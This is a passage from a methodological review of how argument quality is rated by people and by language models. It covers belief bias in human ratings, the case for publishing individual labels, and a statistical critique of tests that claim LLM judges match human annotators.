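The clearest evidence comes from arguments with almost identical text. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. In one, the inconsistent arguments for the left and the right used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning people rated the left-wing version higher and right-leaning people preferred the right-wing version, as one would expect if beliefs were the cause. Another experiment found the same effect when people rated the arguments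 before stating their views, so the questions about belief had not created it.

The effect also appears outside American politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found it among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration. People also judge research this way. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, people who believed that violent video games affect players rated a study that found an effect higher than one that found none (4.71 against 3.21), while sceptics rated the study that found none higher (4.15 against 3.36).

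Deans-Browne worked on several of these studies, so they are not fully independent replications. But Deans-Browne and colleagues cite older work by Stanovich and West, who had eight philosophy experts confirm which arguments were strong. In that work too, people's beliefs predicted their ratings better than the strength of the arguments did.

Whether the effect is irrational is less clear. Someone who knows that a premise is false has a good reason to mark the argument down, and Bayesian accounts of argument allow prior beliefs to influence how convincing an argument seems. Taber and Lodge grant that a carefully formed attitude may deserve more trust than a new argument from a political opponent, but add that people who always bend new information to fit their views can't learn from it. The effect is harder to defend in the 2025 experiment with 112 people, where participants were told to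 judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, not whether the conclusion was true.

The effect also doesn't have to come from party loyalty. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Americans' beliefs about the climate correlated only moderately with their party (0.34 and 0.44 in two studies), and most people in both parties believed that humans cause climate change.

Strong beliefs don't necessarily make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) reduced the ratings to two categories and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad. Their other analysis didn't show this, so the result seems to depend on the method.

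### Whether to keep every label

Researchers can look for these causes only if they know who gave each rating, and published datasets seldom include this information. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets and found that only 24 include individual raters' labels. They consider 14 of these useful for studying differences between raters. They found no information about the raters' backgrounds for 45 of the 103.

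At least two of the 24 datasets include individual labels but don't show which ones came from the same person. Only six give details about each rater, such as age, politics or personality, and five of these include the rater's stance. The Dagstuhl corpus doesn't include the experts' stances, so nobody can use it to test whether their beliefs contributed to their disagreements.

Romberg and colleagues argue that researchers should keep individual labels rather than combine them into one. A majority vote can erase a minority's view, and a model trained on the result learns the preferences of whoever did the rating. Students and researchers, usually with a background in computing, provided the labels for more than half of the hand-labeled datasets. Only five datasets had raters chosen to balance characteristics such as gender or politics.

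Romberg and colleagues imagined a model that perfectly predicts one group's average ratings in the Dagstuhl corpus. If it predicted the experts' averages, its ratings would differ from the crowd's averages by 0.43 to 0.53 points on the three-point scale, and from the students' by 0.61 to 0.71. Some of that gap must come from random error and differences in leniency. For overall quality, the students' averages were also nearly unrelated to the experts' or the crowd's. This is surprising for people reading the same texts, so it would be worth ruling out a problem with the data before attributing the gap to the students' perspective.

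The case for keeping labels is strongest when raters split. Suppose ten people rate two arguments for a ban on fox hunting.

| Argument | Ratings of 1 | Ratings of 2 | Ratings of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

Arguments A and B have the same average score, but everyone rates B as mediocre, while A gets only 1s and 3s. If the people who gave A a 3 already supported the ban, A may be good for rallying supporters but useless for winning over opponents. If the people who gave it a 1 missed its irony, the split has more to do with how clearly A was written. Readers who see only the average won't know that the raters were split, so they'll have no reason to look for the cause.

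A dataset that keeps every label can still include wrong ones. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can come from mistakes and ambiguous texts as well as from subjective judgment, but they don't estimate how much comes from each. They take the low agreement among the Dagstuhl experts as a clear sign of subjectivity, but unclear definitions or errors could lower agreement just as much.

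Some ratings of cogency, in particular, are better than others. Someone who gives top marks for logic to an argument that contradicts its own conclusion has probably missed the contradiction, and a dataset that records this rating as a valid perspective is keeping an error.

There is no answer key for cogency. Deans-Browne and colleagues concede that the line between good and bad everyday arguments is unclear, since even the good ones don't prove their conclusions. But raters can give reasons that others can check. If one rater points out a contradiction and the others then see it, the others' original scores were probably wrong. If they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, averaging their scores would hide a real dispute.

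Publishing the individual labels makes sense on either view. Researchers need them to find errors and can't recover them from an average, and anyone who wants an average can still calculate it.

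## When a model counts as being as good as a human rater

Researchers who say that a language model rates arguments as well as a person may mean that it agrees with the majority of a panel, or that its scores correlate with the panel's average. They may also mean that it can replace one member of the panel without reducing how much the raters agree, or that an expert who doesn't know which labels came from the model likes them as much as the human ones. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the figures for majorities and averages are especially easy to misread.

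### Agreeing with the majority

Suppose a large crowd chooses the better argument in each of many pairs, and 67% of the crowd prefers the same argument in every pair. Two people picked at random from the crowd agree when both side with the majority (0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45) or both side against it (0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11), which is about 56% of the time. A model as good as one of these people would agree with the majority 67% of the time. If researchers compared that 67% with the 56% agreement between two people, the model would seem better than a person when it is only as good.

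The size of the gap depends on how the level of agreement varies from pair to pair. If people were unanimous on about a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would side with the prevailing view 67% of the time on average. Two people would also agree with each other 67% of the time, so there would be no gap. Real data should fall in between.

Researchers rarely know what a large crowd would think, so they often use the majority view of a small panel instead. The table shows how this changes the figures for a panel of three if 67% of the crowd takes the same side on each pair.

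| Rater | Agrees with another person | Agrees with the crowd's prevailing view | Agrees with the panel's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person outside the panel | 56% | 67% | 58% |
| Member of the panel | 56% | 67% | 78% |
| Model that always gives the prevailing view | 67% | 100% | 75% |

Panel members agree with their panel's majority so often because their own votes help decide it. They agree with it more often than a model that always gives the answer most of the crowd would give. Comparing a model with panel members in this way is therefore unfair to the model. Comparing a model's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals is unfair to people. A fair test measures the model and a person against the same majority, with neither one's vote counted in it.

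### Correlating with the average

An average of human ratings contains noise that no model can predict, and this limits how well any model can correlate with it. The averages of ten votes on the IBM arguments have an estimated reliability of 0.59, so 41% of their variance is noise. A model that perfectly reproduced the rest would correlate with the scores at √0.59, or about 0.77. More generally,

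expected correlation = correlation with noise-free scores × √reliability

A model that correlates with these scores at 0.60 would therefore correlate at about 0.78 with the average score from an unlimited number of raters of the same kind.

People also fall well short of the ceiling. The average of another ten workers should correlate with these scores at 0.59, and a single worker's votes at about 0.27. A model at 0.40 would be clearly better than one worker and worse than ten, so a claim that it has reached "human level" means little unless we know how many people it is being compared with.

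*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used correlation as the first of two steps in testing 54 models. The task was to score answers to questions as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with a reference answer, which is more clear-cut than judging the quality of an argument. Three trained people scored each of 1,994 answers, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79.

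A model passed the first step if its scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the average of the three people's scores, and 36 models did. The cutoff is reasonable for labels this reliable. By a rough calculation, the ceiling was about 0.96, and a fourth person's scores would have correlated with the average at about 0.85. On the IBM arguments, the same cutoff would be above the ceiling, so even a perfect model would probably fail.

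The second step checks severity, which correlation ignores. Han and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between the model and each person, averaged the three values, and compared the result with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. They expressed the difference as a z-score:

z = (model's average kappa − people's average kappa) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

They called a model "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Of the 36 models that passed the first step, 23 were human-like, four were super-consistent and nine failed. GPT-4o failed, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of only 0.728.

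The z-score is an unreliable basis for these labels. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. If those numbers were almost equal, a tiny difference would be enough to fail a model. The number of models that pass also depends on the cutoff, rising from 18 at 0.5 to 33 at 1.96. The published z-scores don't follow from the published formula. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below the human average, but a z-score of +0.61.

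Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent models are unusually reliable or miss nuances that divide people. A simpler explanation may be that these models usually give the majority view. A model that does so will agree with individuals more than they agree with each other, as in the first column of the table above. That makes it a good predictor of what most people think, whether or not they are right.

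### Taking one person's place

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid the mismatch between majorities and individuals by comparing the model with one person at a time. They recommend having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. For categories such as "convincing" and "not convincing", the test works as follows:

1. Set one person's labels aside.
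2. For each item, count how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and how many gave the same label as the person set aside. Whichever has more matches wins the item, and equal numbers are a tie.
3. Subtract the share of items the model won from the share the person won. The model beats the person if this difference is significantly smaller than an allowance, called ε (epsilon).
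4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is made because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.2 when they are experts.

Suppose three people and a model label 100 arguments as convincing or not. With the first person set aside, the model wins 12 arguments, that person wins 18, and the other 70 are ties. Ties are common because, when the two remaining people disagree, either label matches exactly one of them. The difference in win rates is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.055. If the first person is an expert, 0.06 is significantly below the allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006), and the model counts as beating them. If the first person is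 a crowd worker, the allowance is 0.1, and the model fails on the same labels (p ≈ 0.23).

A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower cost, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person. For the same gap between model and human, the test is easiest to pass against experts, whose judgment researchers presumably least want to lose. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that researchers can justify, but the choice can decide the result. When they varied the allowance for four models, nearly all passed on every dataset when it was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

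They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets, none of which was about argument quality. With prompts that contained no examples, at least one model passed the test on eight of the ten datasets.

A poor rater can pass the test when people give most items the same score. On a dataset of summaries, a small Mistral model was the only one of six models to pass for "consistency", even though its scores had the lowest correlation with people's, at 0.12. People had given the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and the Mistral model gave it about as often, so it matched them without being much good at telling the summaries apart. The same could happen with global sufficiency in the Dagstuhl corpus, where a model that always gave the lowest score would match the experts most of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives more weight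 to rare labels.

They also prove that a model does best on their test by always giving the panel's majority label or, for numerical scores, the panel's average. A model whose rating reflected a flaw that most of the panel had missed would therefore lose points.

### Replacing people in a changing crowd

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. They repeat this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) increases by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

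The 20 datasets studied by Omar and colleagues include one from Anthropic that rates persuasiveness on a seven-level scale. Alpha among the human raters was 0.31. When the researchers prompted 11 models to reason step by step and replaced one human rater with each model in turn, alpha fell to between 0.01 and 0.18, and no model passed. Other prompts helped some models. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 0.27 after seeing five labeled examples, still below the alpha among humans.

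These are large drops. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure of 0.06 implies that it agreed with individual people no better than chance. But alpha also treats differences in severity as disagreement, so a model could fail even if it ranked the arguments exactly as people did. The result is good evidence that these models can't simply replace a person on this task, but it doesn't show that they are worse than people at telling which arguments are persuasive.

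Across all 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. For example, all 11 text models passed at recognizing the star ratings of restaurant reviews.

Whether a model passes also depends on the test. Omar and colleagues' test agreed with the alternative annotator test in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine of 11 models passed Omar and colleagues' test, but none passed the alternative annotator test. The researchers could check their test against correct answers on only one dataset, a set of labeled photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

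Argument quality has no such answer key, and its labels are often too noisy for the test. When people barely agree, replacing one of them with a random guesser hardly lowers their agreement. In simulations with a human alpha below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed 62% to 92% of the time. It never passed when alpha was above 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only at 0.2 or higher. The crowd ratings of the Dagstuhl arguments don't meet that standard, and the IBM votes probably don't either, so passing on those labels would be very weak evidence that a model is as good as a human rater.

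Some researchers want a model to be indistinguishable from a person, not just no worse. An older procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, fails a model if it changes the panel's agreement too much in either direction. When Omar and colleagues added this rule to their own test, the pass rate of simulated models that were more accurate than people fell from 98% to 3%. The stricter rule makes sense for studying how people disagree, but not for someone who only wants good scores, because it rejects the best models.

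A model can also pass against raters as a whole but fail against some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

### Asking an expert who doesn't know the source

All of these tests use human labels as the standard, so they can't show when the people are wrong. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *Agreement Is Not Quality* by having an outside expert judge both the human and the model labels.

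The researchers used 2,560 messages from a platform where schoolteachers use AI. Three trained people and five models labeled the messages with any of 72 codes, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". The researchers measured agreement by overlap, the number of codes that both raters chose divided by the number that either chose. If one rater chose grading and feedback, and another chose feedback and lesson planning, the overlap would be one-third.

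The average overlap was 0.52 between two people (based on about 284 messages that several people had labeled) and 0.30 between a person and a model. By the usual standard, the models did much worse than people. But an education researcher who had not taken part in the labeling, and who compared pairs of code sets without knowing their source, preferred the models' codes almost as often as the people's. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model that produced a winner, the researcher preferred the person's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times.

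The even split is an average over very different models.

| Model | Overlap with people | Share of comparisons won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37% |

The first three models together won 55% of their comparisons, and the other two won 39%, so a different choice of models would have produced a different headline result. Overlap was also more informative than the paper's title suggests. It failed as a way of comparing models with people, but it was useful for separating stronger models from weaker ones, since the three models that agreed most with people were the three that the expert liked best.

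One likely reason is that the three people had trained together for three rounds, discussed borderline cases and written the definitions of the codes. Some of their 0.52 overlap must reflect habits they had formed as a group, and the same may be true of the Dagstuhl experts. The models received the definitions but took no part in the discussions.

The expert disagreed with how the group applied some codes. The three people agreed fairly well on when to apply a code for English language arts skills (an overlap of 0.48). But when only one of the two sets in a comparison included this code, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% of the time if a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the people shared an overly cautious reading of the code. For "Tiered Scaffolding", the expert instead endorsed 86% of the people's uses and 27% of the models'. These percentages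 are rough because the median code had only 18 such comparisons.

### How much one expert can settle

The study replaces the consensus of three people with the preference of one expert. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the original group, and with only one expert, the study cannot measure how often two would agree.

An expert who chose at random would also produce an even split. The gap between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku is unlikely to be due to chance, so this expert didn't choose entirely at random. But any inconsistency in the expert's choices would pull every model's result toward 50%, making people and models look more alike than they are. Having the expert judge some pairs twice would have shown how large this effect was.

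The expert may also have preferred sets with more codes, which would explain part of the ranking and why people seemed too cautious. The three models with the best results applied 1.6 to 2.1 codes per message, compared with 1.5 for people, while GPT-4o left 41% of the messages without any code. A simple check would be to compare only sets with the same number of codes.

The study shows that a low agreement figure is not enough to conclude that a model is worse than people, and that people who trained together can agree on a reading that an informed outsider rejects. It can't show how often human consensus about arguments is wrong, because identifying what a teacher is asking for is quite different from judging an argument.

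For arguments, a blind comparison would be more useful for cogency than for effectiveness. A whole panel can overlook the same unsupported premise, while the standard for effectiveness is the audience's own reaction. The comparison would need several experts.

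## Language models scoring single arguments and speeches

The simplest way to have a language model rate arguments is to show it one argument and ask for a score. In a 2024 position paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues expected instruction-following models to make such scoring much more reliable, because they were trained on enough text to judge arguments from many contexts. They added that the models would need to be taught theories of argument systematically, not just given clever prompts. The same year, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested models using prompts alone, in what they believed was the first study of how language models rate argument quality.

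### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on the Dagstuhl corpus

The researchers gave posts from the Dagstuhl corpus to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Each prompt covered one post and one of the fifteen dimensions, and the model could answer low, medium, high or "cannot judge". Half of the prompts used the experts' definitions, and half used the plain-language definitions written for students. Each kind had two versions, one of which included a request to explain the score. They ran every prompt at least three times at a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for the randomness of the output.

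They also tried two small versions of Meta's Llama 2. The one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) didn't produce scores, and the one with 13 billion produced scores that looked random.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues treated each run as a separate rater and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across all fifteen dimensions together.

| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.40 |
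| Three students per post | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5, score only | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5, score and explanation | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| PaLM 2, score only | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| PaLM 2, score and explanation | 0.76 to 0.78 |

They conclude that models rate argument quality more consistently than people do. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) also compares consistency across repeated runs of a model with consistency across different human annotators, using arguments about finance.

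The comparison is misleading because the human figures measure agreement between different people, while the model figures measure how consistently a model repeats its own scores. An equivalent human test would have one expert rate the same posts three times. That expert would presumably agree with their own earlier scores much more than with a colleague's, but nobody has tested this on the Dagstuhl corpus.

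Self-consistency also depends on the model's temperature, which the researchers choose. At a temperature of zero, a model picks its most likely answer every time, so its alpha would be close to 1 even if its judgment were bad. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown repeated runs to behave like different annotators, and that the high agreement between runs may be evidence that they don't.

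A model can give very consistent ratings when a prompt is repeated but different ones when it is reworded. PaLM 2's ratings agreed almost perfectly across repeats of the same prompt, but alpha was 0.77 between its ratings with the expert and student versions. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured "medium" with the experts' definitions and gave more high scores with the students'.

Low self-consistency is more informative than high self-consistency, because a rater's scores can't correlate with anyone else's at more than the square root of their own reliability. Llama 2's scores were random, so they were useless as a measure of anything. For GPT-3.5, an alpha of 0.73 puts the limit at roughly 0.85, far above any agreement with people that the study found. The difference between 0.73 and 0.99 is therefore almost no help in deciding which model is the better judge.

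### Agreement with people on the clear cases

To compare the models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only the posts on which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. For the experts, this left 53 to 136 of the 304 posts, depending on the dimension. PaLM 2's highest alpha was 0.71, on appropriateness and global relevance. It generally agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did, and more with experts than with students.

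The alpha of 0.71 can't be compared directly with the 0.17 that the experts reached with each other on appropriateness, because the two figures come from different sets of posts. The set behind the 0.71 leaves out every post on which people disagreed, which makes the task easier for any rater.

A simple example shows how much easier it is to agree with raters when they are unanimous. Suppose people judge arguments as good or bad, and each verdict is equally common. On half of the arguments, 90% of people would give the same verdict, and on the other half they would split evenly. Two people picked at random would agree on 66% of all the arguments, which gives a kappa of 0.32. But if three people have already agreed on an argument, a fourth would agree with them 80% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.59, even though the fourth is no better a judge than the other three. A fair benchmark for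 PaLM 2 would be a fourth expert rating the same unanimous posts, but the study doesn't have one.

GPT-3.5 did worst on local and global sufficiency, where its alpha with the experts was negative. A model that tends to give "medium" scores will often disagree with experts who mostly gave the lowest score, so its negative alpha, like the crowd workers' on global sufficiency, doesn't necessarily mean that it ranked the posts backwards.

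PaLM 2's results also rest on fewer posts, because it gave no score in about 23% of cases, compared with 1% for GPT-3.5. Most of the gaps came from Google's content policies, which blocked arguments about pornography and arguments with offensive language. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, but these were not missing at random, so the two models rated slightly different material. Skipping offensive posts is also a practical problem for someone who needs scores for a whole debate, because those posts are often the ones a moderator most wants to assess.

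### Adding model ratings to a human panel

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend using models as additional annotators, because they claim that adding model ratings to human ones can significantly improve agreement. Adding one PaLM 2 rating to the three experts' ratings lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37. Alpha was back at 0.40 with two PaLM 2 ratings and reached 0.50 with five.

The rise in alpha is very little evidence about the experts. Alpha is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and every added model rating creates new pairs, either of an expert and the model or of two runs of the same model. The calculated column in the table is not from the paper. It gives the average over all pairs if experts agree with each other at 0.40, experts agree with PaLM 2 at 0.35, and runs of PaLM 2 agree with each other at 0.75. The 0.35 and 0.75 were chosen to fit.

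| PaLM 2 ratings added | Expert pairs | Expert-model pairs | Model-model pairs | Calculated alpha | Reported alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two numbers reproduce the series to within 0.01, and the higher one is close to PaLM 2's self-consistency when it had to explain its scores. In this calculation, agreement among the experts and between the experts and the model does not increase. Alpha rises only because PaLM 2's ratings agree with each other and pairs of those ratings make up a growing share of all pairs. With 20 added ratings, alpha would reach about 0.65.

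Adding repeated ratings from a useless model could also raise alpha. If someone generated one set of random scores and added five identical copies to the experts' ratings, alpha would by the same calculation be 0.40, no different from the experts' alone. With ten copies, it would be 0.59. The actual data show a milder version of this effect for GPT-3.5. Adding one set of its ratings, made with the students' definitions, lowered the experts' alpha to 0.30, but adding five sets raised it to 0.42.

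The first added rating is the informative one, because it creates no pairs of model runs. Three experts form three pairs, and one model rating adds three more, so

expert-model agreement ≈ 2 × new alpha − old alpha

This gives an agreement with an expert of about 0.34 for PaLM 2 and 0.20 to 0.24 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.40 between experts. PaLM 2 therefore came fairly close to the experts' agreement with each other, a better result for the model than any in the paper's discussion of consistency. It did worse with the students. Adding one PaLM 2 rating lowered their alpha from 0.37 to 0.27 or 0.29, which implies an agreement of about 0.2, although the researchers had inflated the 0.37 by keeping the student ratings that agreed best.

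Even the 0.34 may be too high, because it pools all fifteen dimensions. The experts' alpha is 0.40 when pooled but averages about 0.30 across the separate dimensions. Some dimensions got much lower scores than others, so a rater could gain some agreement just by knowing that forum posts rarely rebut objections, without telling one post from another.

A newer model has passed the version of this test that adds one rating, though on a different task. *PRAIB* (2026) added model ratings to panels of human reviewers who had scored papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine learning conferences. GPT-5 was the only model that did not lower the panels' alpha. *PRAIB* interprets this as GPT-5 agreeing with the reviewers more than another human reviewer would have. That follows if alpha rose, but a model can reach this level of agreement by predicting what most reviewers will say.

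Using several different models is better than running one model repeatedly, but it doesn't remove the problem. Alpha between GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, depending on the prompts, so in most cases the two models probably agreed with each other more than either did with people. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found strong agreement among leading models that judged automated debates, partly because some of them came from the same family. Accuracy estimates based on this consensus did not reliably match the models' official scores, and the gap was largest for the maxim of quality, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe to be true and have evidence for. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) similarly found that combining repeated answers from one model adds little when its errors are correlated.

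### Twenty-three models on debate speeches

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested models on much longer texts with far better human ratings. They used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 614 words each. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, its automatic debating system. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the topic.

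Human expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches. The other 479 came from automatic methods, including Project Debater, a version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, and programs that combined arguments people had written. The collection therefore contains some obviously bad speeches, which makes ranking easier.

The 23 models included several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, along with Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. They received nearly the same instructions as the annotators. Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement in two ways.

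The first measure was weighted kappa between individuals. The researchers calculated it for each pair of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then replaced each person in turn with a model. Several models matched the human average, and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters exceeded it. This supports the claim that a good model can stand in for one annotator. It doesn't show that Qwen judges speeches better than people do, because a model could beat the human average by usually giving the prevailing view of each speech.

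The second measure was Kendall's tau-c between the model's scores and the average of all 15 human ratings, over all the speeches. Tau-c is a rank correlation designed for two scales with different numbers of possible values, such as a model's five scores and the many possible averages of 15 ratings. It has the advantage of using every speech and a much more stable human score, but Sternlicht and colleagues don't report how well a single person would do on it, so their claim that models match people depends only on kappa.

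Larger models generally did better on both measures, with a clear jump at about 7 billion parameters. But the two measures ranked some models differently. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a higher kappa than the version with 70 billion, but a lower tau. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters had a higher kappa than GPT-4o.

### Why kappa and tau rank the models differently

The two measures differ in how they treat severity. Suppose a person and two models rate five speeches.

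| | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Speech 3 | Speech 4 | Speech 5 | Weighted kappa with the person | Tau-c with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Strict model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Erratic model | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The strict model ranks the speeches in the same order as the person but scores them one or two points lower. The erratic model gives the same average score as the person but reverses the order of speeches 2 and 3. The erratic model scores twice as high as the strict one on quadratically weighted kappa, but half as high on tau-c.

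The stronger models also ranked the real speeches much as people did but gave lower scores overall. Sternlicht and colleagues found that models whose scores were distributed like people's tended to have better kappas, even when they ranked the speeches less well. They attribute this to the way kappa corrects for chance. The example suggests a more direct cause, since a constant difference in severity lowers kappa but doesn't affect tau.

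Kappa is also noisier than tau. It compares the model with one person on as few as 50 speeches, so that person's quirks and which speeches they happened to rate can change the order of models with similar scores. Tau uses the average of 15 ratings, which removes most of this noise. Tau is therefore the better guide for choosing a model to rank speeches.

Formatting errors may also have made the smaller models look worse. When the researchers couldn't extract a score from a model's answer, for example because it was in the wrong place, they recorded it as −1, which is below the lowest possible score. Asking models to justify their scores slightly improved the results of most larger models but worsened those of some smaller ones. The researchers suspect the smaller models did worse partly because they made more of these errors when asked for a justification.

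### Lower scores for machine-made speeches

The strong models were stricter with some kinds of speech than with others. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters gave the human debaters an average of about 4, similar to the average people gave them. It gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The gap was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments. Other strong models showed similar patterns.

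Sternlicht and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The first is that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out extreme ones, but this can't explain why the models' average for a whole group of speeches is two points lower, since averaging doesn't change a group's mean. The second, which fits the data better, is that strong models score more decisively and exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches. The human annotators may also have been too generous. GPT-2 wrote fluent sentences that often didn't form an argument, and people reading 600 words of it may have given it the benefit of the doubt.

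Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each topic. Five of the best-performing models rated them above the human experts' speeches, so the models were not simply biased against machine-written text. A preference for their own output can't explain all of the high ratings, because Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 also rated GPT-4.1's speeches above the experts'.

No one asked people whether they also preferred GPT-4.1's speeches. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's were neatly divided into an introduction, three arguments and a summary, a difference in layout that a live audience might not have noticed. When the researchers summarized the reasons Llama 3.3 gave for its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out as the clearest and most coherent. The models' ability to rank speeches had also been shown only on a collection whose best automatic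 speeches predate modern language models, so their agreement with people there may not carry over to polished text.

Averaging several models improved the results of a group of three weaker models (GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) by about five points, but it did not help the stronger models. One would expect this if the stronger models' remaining errors are largely the same.

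### Later tests on short arguments

Later tests have returned to short arguments with newer models, and the results vary widely. *ArgBench* had models label arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus as low, medium or high on a given dimension. It scored the models by macro-F1, which averages how accurately a model uses each of the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A perfect rater would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.33 if the labels were equally common.

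| Model | Setup | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No training on the task | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-32b | Four examples in the prompt | 0.502 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | Four examples in the prompt | 0.433 |
| Mistral-22b | No examples | 0.343 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Trained on part of the corpus | 0.562 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32b | Trained on 45 other argument tasks | 0.562 |

Mistral-22b did badly partly because it gave the middle label 83% of the time on this corpus and GAQCorpus together. Qwen3-32b's score dropped to 0.381 when it was told to reason step by step. This is not good evidence that reasoning hurts, because on 76% of the test items in the benchmark's quality tasks, the model reached its output limit before answering and the researchers assigned it a random label.

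*ArgBench* concludes that judging argument quality is the hardest of its five skills for language models. At least part of the reason is that the experts who labelled the posts often disagreed. Based on how often all three Dagstuhl experts, or at least two of them, agreed on a post, any two experts gave the same label only 52% to 56% of the time. If the three labels were about equally common, an expert predicting another expert's labels would also score near 0.5. By that rough calculation, GPT-4.1 was about as good as an expert at predicting an expert, though a majority label would be easier to match than an individual one. Even a model trained on the experts' labels only reached 0.562.

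The worst result comes from *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated debates in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored the strength of claims from 0 to 1. On 97 of the IBM arguments, its scores had a correlation of only 0.089 with the crowd's ratings. With so few arguments, this can't be distinguished from zero, and it is below the roughly 0.27 expected from a single crowd worker. A much smaller program trained on ratings of this kind reached 0.72.

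GPT-4o-mini and the crowd workers did somewhat different tasks, however. GPT-4o-mini extracted a claim from each argument, rewrote it, and scored how much it supported one side of the debate, while the crowd workers read the original argument and said whether they would recommend it to a friend. The trained program had also learned from the same family of data, and its 0.72 is so close to the estimated ceiling of 0.77 that it may have seen some of the test arguments before. Yang and colleagues show that GPT-4o-mini's strength scores are a poor substitute for the crowd's ratings, but not that language models can't rate these arguments.

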